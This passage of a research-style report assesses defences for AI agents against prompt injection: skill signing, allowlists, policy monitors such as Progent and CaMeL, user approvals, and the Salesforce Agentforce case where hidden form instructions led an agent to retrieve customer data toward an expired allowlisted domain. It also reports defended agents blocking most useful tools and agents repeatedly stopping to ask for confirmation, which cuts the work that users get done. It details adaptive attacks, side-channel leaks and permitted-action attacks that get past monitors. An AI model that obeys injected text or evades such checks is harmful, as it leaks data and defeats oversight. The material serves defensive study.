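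### When a trusted person supplies someone else's words

All these skills came from publishers the firm would not have known. A signature can also mislead when the signer is trusted and honest. Suppose a recruiter pastes an applicant's email into a request to the assistant and adds a line asking for a reply. If the software signs the request as the recruiter's, the signature covers both the recruiter's line and the applicant's email. It proves that the recruiter submitted the email, but the software may treat it as proof that the recruiter wrote the email.

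Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed fully specified how provenance labels are first assigned. They expect real deployments to fail on details such as which header, passage or upstream agent a label should refer to. In the recruiter's request, for example, a correct label would have to change partway through a single message.

Even a small rate of labeling errors can matter. If an agent reads 1,000 passages a day and its software labels 99.9% of them correctly, about one a day gets the wrong label. An attacker can also try to cause an error, for instance by writing an email that a recruiter is likely to paste. Cryptography does not prevent these errors, because the software signs a wrong label just as securely as a correct one.

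Keyfactor advises against signing users' chat messages. Following this advice avoids giving pasted text an unwarranted signature, but the software must still decide how far to trust the message, because most systems give a user's request more authority than a document.

### An honest document can contain someone else's instruction

The consultancy might publish a guide to spotting doctored CVs and quote a hidden instruction in it as an example. Its staff wrote the guide honestly, and its signature covers the whole text, including the example. A human reader understands that the consultancy is quoting the instruction and doesn't want anyone to obey it. Philosophers call this the difference between using a sentence and mentioning it. A label on the whole document cannot show which sentences are only mentioned, so the model has to infer this from the surrounding text.

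Scanners have the same problem. In the ClawHub data, static analysis flagged 433 skills for prompt-injection instructions, but pattern matching alone cannot show whether such text is an attack, a warning or a test case. One skill had injection wording and a malware detection, but ClawHub rated it only suspicious, pending human review. Koc and colleagues cite it as an example of how the evidence and the final verdict can legitimately differ.

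The reverse problem arises when an agent should act on a stranger's words. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it requests to the calendar. The sender has no authority over the agent, but what the agent should do depends on the email. The sender's signature would not settle whether the agent should add the meeting.

Some systems ask the user to approve such actions, but people may approve bad requests too. Narisetty and colleagues know of no principled account of which tasks of this kind can be made secure, and they consider finding one the field's deepest open problem.

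### Harm without an injected instruction

An agent can do harm even when every instruction it follows is genuine. In August 2026, Rehberger reported that a coding agent could be led to run an attacker's file without mistaking anyone's text for an instruction. Checking the signature on the user's request would not have prevented this, because the request was genuine. An allowlist of programs might have, because it blocks any file not on it, regardless of why the agent tries to run it.

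False information can have a similar effect. An applicant who invents a qualification gives the assistant no instructions, but may still get a better score. If the applicant signed the CV, the firm would know who had lied. Controls on an agent's actions also do not prevent harm from a misleading summary or an undeserved score that a person then relies on. Narisetty and colleagues list this as a harm that such controls do not address, and note that CaMeL excludes it from its goals.

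A text can cause harm even when its author is honest. The consultancy's skill might include an instruction to delete applicants' files once a post is filled. The same signed instruction could be sensible for most of the consultancy's customers but disastrous for a firm that must keep the files for a legal dispute.

Koc and colleagues argue more generally that trust in a skill depends on how its purpose and the access it requests fit the setting in which an agent uses it. Their data give this some support. SkillSpector flagged 1,196 skills that ClawHub rated clean, and 996 that it rated suspicious, for possibly sending data out of the user's system. Some honest skills exist to send data out, such as one that delivers email summaries to a channel the user has chosen.

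### What a signature adds when it cannot show safety

The better argument for signing is that it limits who can attack and helps defenders respond afterwards. Stuxnet's makers had to obtain keys from real companies, an obstacle that would stop many less capable attackers. The missing attestations on the later Ultralytics releases helped investigators work out what had happened. If an agent's software checks for revoked keys, revoking a malicious publisher's key can also block copies of a skill that users have already installed, which deleting the skill from a marketplace does not do by itself.

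How much signing limits who can publish depends on who can get a key. Nesbitt describes how the Linux distributions Debian and Fedora accept source code only from a vetted group of packagers, build the programs on their own machines and sign the results. Most registries for programming languages let anyone with an account upload a package. A signature from an open registry may therefore show only that someone uploaded the package, whereas one from Debian also shows that the packager was vetted.

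The difference can be put in terms of odds, meaning the number of harmful skills for each harmless one:

odds(harmful, if signed) = odds(harmful) × P(signed, if harmful) / P(signed, if harmless)

Suppose 2% of the skills in a marketplace are harmful, and signing is voluntary. If 90% of the harmless skills are signed but only 30% of the harmful ones are, then about 0.7% of the signed skills are harmful, roughly a third of the overall rate. A signature would then be useful evidence that a skill is harmless.

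Suppose the marketplace makes signing mandatory and gives a key to anyone who asks. Every skill is then signed, so the fraction on the right equals 1 and a signature no longer helps users tell good skills from bad. Mandatory signing can still make users safer if having to prove an identity discourages attackers from publishing. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends much more on the identity check than on the cryptography.

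### Measuring a marketplace before and after signing

The best test would be to measure the share of harmful skills in a marketplace before and after it made signing mandatory, using the same method both times. Estimates for ClawHub show why the method has to stay the same. Bitdefender found in early 2026 that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious, according to Unit 42. Koi Security's first count works out at 12%. *ClawdPwned*, a separate audit, classed 49 of 2,556 skills (1.9%) as likely malicious, and ClawHub's own verdicts in May put the figure at 0.3%. The auditors examined different skills and used different criteria, so these numbers don't show a fall from 17% to 0.3%. If a marketplace changed its scanner in the same month as it introduced signing, it could easily attribute a fall in harmful skills to the wrong change.

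Human reviewers would therefore need to examine random samples from both periods without knowing which skills were signed. If the true rate were 0.3%, they would need about 16,000 skills from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that signing had halved it. At 1.9%, about 2,400 would be enough.

The marketplace could also require signing from randomly chosen groups of new publishers first, which would help separate the effect of signing from that of other changes. Some groups could sign with a key tied to an ordinary online account, and others with a key tied to a verified legal identity. If only the legal identity check reduced the number of harmful skills, the benefit would come from making identities hard to replace.

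The share of skills that are harmful is only one outcome worth measuring. Even if signing leaves that share unchanged, fewer people might install a harmful skill before the marketplace blocks it, or banned publishers might return less often. Signing might also drive away honest hobbyists who do not want to prove who they are. Separately counting harmful skills with valid signatures from established publishers would show how much danger remains when the signature correctly identifies the author.

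## Can an allowlist be strict enough to protect and loose enough to be useful?

A signed skill from an honest publisher can still lead an agent to do harm, so firms also need limits on what their agents can do. Progent, CaMeL and FIDES, which check an agent's tool calls against a policy, stopped nearly all attacks in their creators' tests. But most of those attacks weren't adapted to the defence, and most of the tasks were simple enough to plan in advance. In 2026 other researchers tested some of these systems against attackers who adapt to them, and on tasks that change as the agent works.

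### Repeating the Progent test with a small model

Narisetty and colleagues reported their own test of Progent in June 2026. They work for LaunchSafe, which has an interest in the result because its security tools for agents use the same approach. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with about seven billion parameters. They used the same model to write Progent's policies, whereas Progent's creators had used GPT-4o.

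The test used the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and paired each one with every attack goal in that setting. The researchers ran the agent without a defence, then with Progent against AgentDojo's standard attack, and then with Progent against an adaptive attack of their own. Progent's policy model can add permissions in response to what the tools return, so the adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs. The figures for completed tasks come from runs under the standard attack.

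| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| Office work | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 |

Progent cut the average attack success rate to about a sixth of its original level, and the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the adaptive attack's milder wording, meant to reassure the policy model, also made the agent less likely to obey. The 2.6% success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They call the evidence only suggestive because it comes from one hand-written attack on one weak model. They did not use software to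 search for a better attack, or try attacks that need only permitted actions. The three runs gave similar figures but used the same tasks, so they don't show how Progent would do on others.

The security result comes from the banking and Slack settings, because no attack worked in the office setting even without a defence. There, the small model answered the user's question and ignored the injected instruction. Progent still halved the number of office tasks the agent completed, though it had no successful attacks to prevent there. The defended agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues found almost no loss of utility with GPT-4o, so the weak policy model may explain much of the difference.

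### Attacks that improve with each attempt

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, had a language model write the attacks. It proposes an injection, learns how many times the injection worked, and revises it over six rounds without knowing which defence it faces. The researchers ran this attacker against agents built on five models, using 389 combinations of user task and attack goal from AgentDojo. The table shows how often its attacks succeeded, and how many tasks the agents completed when there was no attack, in percent:

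| Model | Attack success: no defence | Progent | CaMeL | Tasks completed: no defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 63.2 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 63.2 | 57.9 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 89.5 | 78.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 77.2 | 73.7 | 52.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 70.2 | 63.2 | 40.4 |

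Adapting the attack helped much more against filters than against these two systems. A filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeed. With Progent, attacks on the same model succeeded 8.2% of the time when fixed and 7.7% when adaptive. This supports LaunchSafe's finding with a better attack and more models. It makes sense because rewording an injection doesn't change the account number that a monitor checks. An attacker who knew the policy might still do better than one who had to guess.

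The case for a monitor is less clear with Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted nearly all the attacks by itself. Progent reduced successful attacks from about seven to two in 389, but the agent completed 7 percentage points fewer tasks. A firm might accept that tradeoff if its agent pays invoices, since one successful attack could be expensive, but might reasonably decline it if the agent sorts email.

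CaMeL gave the strongest protection overall, but it cut the number of completed tasks by more than half on three of the five models. Its planning model has to write a working program before it sees any data, which weaker models often fail to do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a study of CaMeL in groups of agents, identifies another problem that is easier to fix. The program has to extract facts from each tool's results, so the planning model must know the format of those results in advance, but AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave it out. Someone has to add it once for each set of tools.

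### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. A defence that holds an agent to its first plan can therefore score well on AgentDojo and fail in ordinary use. AgentDojo also contains few legitimate instructions in outside text, so a defence can ignore all instructions there with little effect on its score.

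Li and colleagues wrote 60 harder tasks involving shopping, everyday errands and the software site GitHub. Each one requires the agent to plan as it goes and to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, with 33 tools available, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Without an attack, the agents completed these percentages:

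| Model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Progent kept the attack success rate below 2% on all four models, compared with 11.9% to 37.8% without a defence. But its policy model struggled to choose permissions from so many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until Progent blocked almost every useful tool late in a task. CaMeL's fixed program could not take steps that became necessary only after the agent had read something. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but this is little evidence of protection because the agent never finished its work.

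These results come from older models, and newer ones would probably write better plans and policies. The researchers also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents kept stopping to ask. The test therefore doesn't show how many tasks Progent or CaMeL could have completed with occasional user approval.

Training balanced protection and usefulness better in this test. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to ignore injected instructions, completed 55% of the tasks, and 9% of the attacks on it succeeded. But these attacks were fixed, and adaptive attacks in the Nasr study succeeded against the same model 96% of the time.

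A narrower check may interfere less with the agent's work. Ma and colleagues also tested ROPE, a system that several of them had designed. It checks only the sensitive arguments in a tool call, such as a payee, which must come from the user and not from untrusted text. On the AgentDyn tasks with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced task completion from 46.7% to 43.3% and the success rate of adaptive attacks from 59.1% to 2.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, task completion fell further, from 36.7% to 25.0%. The test suggests that an allowlist can be strict about a few arguments and leave the agent free to plan, but others need to repeat it because ROPE's designers ran it.

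### Who writes the policy

People can write the rules for an agent once, before it starts work. A security team can then inspect the whole policy, and hostile text can't influence it. But writing the rules takes a lot of work. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own test on the AgentDyn tasks because it would have needed extensive policies for each setting.

Rules that cover every task also can't account for what each user wants. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) give the example of an email address that users wanted to write to in some runs and an attacker wanted to write to in others. Including the address in the list lets the attack through, and leaving it out blocks the honest requests. They gave Progent one policy per agent, based on the tools and data in the test environment. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, it allowed 93.7% of harmless runs and blocked 88.4% of attacks.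 On a larger and more varied collection of runs, it blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of harmless runs.

Progent was designed to have a model write a separate policy for each request. The model can then include the address only when the user asks to write to it, but the monitor also enforces any mistakes the model makes. When a model wrote the policies, agents completed between 3% and 25% of the AgentDyn tasks. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 93.7%, which counts recorded runs that the monitor would have allowed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that who or what writes the policy matters at least as much as the monitor.

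Sequeira and Iqbal try to avoid writing policies by learning the limits from an agent's past runs. Their system, Agent-Sentry, records whether each argument in a tool call came from the user, from a trusted source such as a contact list, or from untrusted text. A classifier compares the call with earlier harmless and harmful runs, then allows it, blocks it or leaves it undecided. For undecided calls, software checks whether sensitive values come from a trusted source and appear on an allowlist built from earlier harmless runs. A language model decides the remaining cases by comparing the call with the user's request.

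The researchers built two versions of the classifier, one trained by machine learning and one made of simple rules. They tested both on recorded runs. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmless runs allowed, then the percentage of attacks blocked:

| Runs that set the limits | Runs in the test | Trained classifier | Simple rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own collection | Other runs from that collection | 96.4 / 96.8 | 89.3 / 95.3 |
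| Researchers' own collection | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 64.4 / 90.9 | 79.1 / 95.0 |
| Mainly AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Other runs from those benchmarks | 69.1 / 91.2 | 87.1 / 93.2 |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | The same runs | Not tested | 95.1 / 94.3 |

The figures in the paper's summary come from the last row, where the system had already seen every run in the test. Sequeira and Iqbal consider this a fair comparison with Progent and CaMeL, whose policies also reflect knowledge of the environment. But the second row, where the trained classifier blocked more than a third of the harmless runs, is a better guide for a firm whose staff start asking for new things.

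On the researchers' own collection, the trained version was fast because it needed the language model for only 3.1% of decisions. A more serious weakness is that Agent-Sentry relies on the agent's own model, which an attacker is trying to mislead, to report where each argument came from. Agent-Sentry checks some of these reports against the original text but can't check them all. The tests also replayed old runs, so no attacker could adapt to the defence.

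### When an email has to decide what the agent does

Ma and colleagues sort tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. In some tasks, the user specifies the action and every detail, as when they ask the agent to change their account's postal address to one they provide. In others, the user specifies the action but leaves a detail open, as when the office manager asks the agent to pay the amount on the cleaning company's invoice. In the hardest tasks, the user asks the agent to carry out whatever instructions are in an email or a to-do list.

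Of the 117 tasks used from the two benchmarks, only 35 were fully specified. Another 66 left a detail open, and 16 left the action itself open. On AgentDojo, the fixed attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user had specified everything, 63.9% when a detail was open and 87.5% when the action was open. When the action is open, the agent has to look for its instructions in material such as an email, so it has little reason to reject an attacker's instructions there.

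An exact allowlist suits fully specified tasks because the user has already supplied everything the list needs to contain. When a task leaves a detail open, the firm can often provide a second source for it, such as a list of approved suppliers. This doesn't work when the task leaves the action itself open. If the office manager tells the agent to deal with a building manager's email, the honest requests and an attacker's additions arrive in the same text with the same "untrusted" label, so a rule based on origin must block both or allow both.

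On many tasks with an open action, Progent's policy permitted only tools that read. This kept attack success low, but it also stopped the agent from doing what the user wanted. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the adaptive attacks still succeeded in 5 of the 24 AgentDojo cases of this kind. Using a model to judge each request isn't fully reliable either. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that theirs would not reliably catch a false invoice that looks real.

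### Asking the user without asking too often

The usual remedy is to have the user approve any action that the policy can't settle. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this changes how researchers should measure the cost of a defence. Many companies already make their agents ask before every consequential action. Earlier studies compared a defended agent that could never ask with an undefended one that, in practice, would have asked all the time. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, instead count approvals and measure

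completion(*k*) = tasks completed with at most *k* approvals each / all tasks.

Prudentia is an agent based on FIDES. In FIDES, the main model gets no information about the policy until the monitor blocks a call. Prudentia tells the model which tools have restrictions and how its own conversation is labeled. Before opening any untrusted text, the model must explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards. The model can often find a way to reach the goal without needing approval.

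The table shows results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five repeats. Approvals are totals across all the tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approvals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3 |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1 |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1 |

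With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals to FIDES's 36.8 but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On a second benchmark, for agents that use a web browser, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. Its tasks were to post a comment or vote for a post, neither of which depends on what a stranger has written, so the result doesn't show how well Prudentia handles tasks that do.

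For the hard case, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a text before the model reads it. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items. If the user endorses the email, it counts as trusted under FIDES's labels, and the agent can carry out all ten items without asking the user to approve each one. This is riskier, because one careless endorsement also lets the agent carry out any harmful item in the list. Separate approvals would at least show the user the harmful action.

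Both methods depend on the user noticing something wrong. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would refuse every harmful request, and their experiments included no people. They cite earlier research on approval fatigue, in which people who see frequent warnings start to accept them without thinking. In the Anthropic test that Willison described, few testers refused even a clearly dangerous command. If users miss most dangerous requests, removing half of the harmless ones will help only if users then examine the rest more carefully, and nobody measured here whether they do.

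Approval requests might work better if they showed users the labels and origin of the data behind an action, as Kolluri and colleagues suggest. For a £480 payment, the agent's software could show the office manager that the account number came from an email and doesn't match the firm's supplier list. This part of the request would stay reliable even if the email was hostile.

### Harms that never reach the monitor

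A monitor that checks tool calls can't stop an injection that only makes the agent write a misleading summary. Sequeira and Iqbal exclude such attacks from their aims, including ones that put a link to a fraudulent site in the agent's answer. These attacks can also undermine human approval, since a manager who has just read a false summary of an invoice is more likely to approve the wrong payment.

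Information can also escape through a side channel, which reveals a secret through a system's behavior without sending the secret itself. Suppose an agent reads an applicant's salary in a private file and opens a public web page only if the figure is above £50,000. The request contains no private data, so it passes a check of its arguments, but whoever runs the page can tell from it that the salary is above £50,000. A series of *n* such yes-or-no signals can distinguish up to 2ⁿ possibilities, so twenty could pick out one value from about a million.

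Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's creators demonstrated two leaks of this type against their own system. One used an indirect dependency, as in the salary example, and the other used an error that the attacker could trigger. To close such leaks, a monitor would have to track both private data and every decision it affects. This would make the monitor larger and harder to verify, and it would probably block more legitimate work.

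Attackers can also stay within the permitted actions, as in the AgentDojo attack that steered an agent towards a different hotel. Narisetty and colleagues want to test Progent against such attacks next. A Salesforce weakness made public in 2025 shows how a permitted action can become dangerous after someone has approved it.

### The approved domain that expired

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with a company's customer records. Many companies also use a Salesforce web form that lets strangers send enquiries. Researchers at Noma Security found that an attacker could hide instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent followed both the employee's request and the hidden instructions, and retrieved sensitive customer data.

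Salesforce had an allowlist to stop such data from leaving. But one domain on the list had expired, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that anyone could buy it for as little as $5. The new owner would receive whatever the agent sent there. Salesforce Ben quotes Noma as calling the domain a "trusted exfiltration channel".

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, the flaw had a severity score of 9.4. Salesforce took back control of the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* notes that Noma sells security for AI agents, but Salesforce's repairs are good evidence that the weakness was real.

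Salesforce trusted the domain's owner, but its allowlist recorded only the domain name. Software allowlists that approve everything in a folder have a similar weakness if an attacker gains permission to write there. Salesforce could have caught the problem by regularly checking who owned each domain. It could also have added a rule that text from strangers may not determine where data is sent. That rule would have protected the data regardless of who owned the domain, but it would also have blocked some legitimate replies to enquiries.

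### Testing protection and usefulness together

A decisive test would measure attack success and completed work in the same runs, on current models, with and without an allowlist. The people or models writing the policies would see the agent's tools and job description but none of the test tasks, because the Agent-Sentry results show that scores can be misleadingly high when a system has already seen the test. Many tasks would not specify which action to take, and the outside text would contain both honest and hostile instructions.

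Attackers would know the policy and could revise their attempts. An attack would count as successful if it caused harm through permitted actions, leaked data through a side channel or misled the user with a false summary. Real office workers would handle the approvals alongside their ordinary work, and dangerous requests would be rare, as they are in practice. The researchers would report the number of completed tasks, successful attacks and model calls for zero, one, two or more approvals per task.

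Sixty tasks are too few to reliably detect a fall in completion from 50% to 40%. If an agent completes half of them, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Researchers would need roughly 390 independent tasks in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

If agents with an allowlist completed nearly as many tasks as agents without one, needed few approvals and resisted the informed attackers, firms could reasonably use allowlists for general office assistants. If they did so only on the fully specified tasks, allowlists would still suit agents with narrow jobs, such as paying known suppliers. An assistant that acts on whatever arrives by email would then need a person to check its important actions, and the results for the office workers would show how effective that check was.
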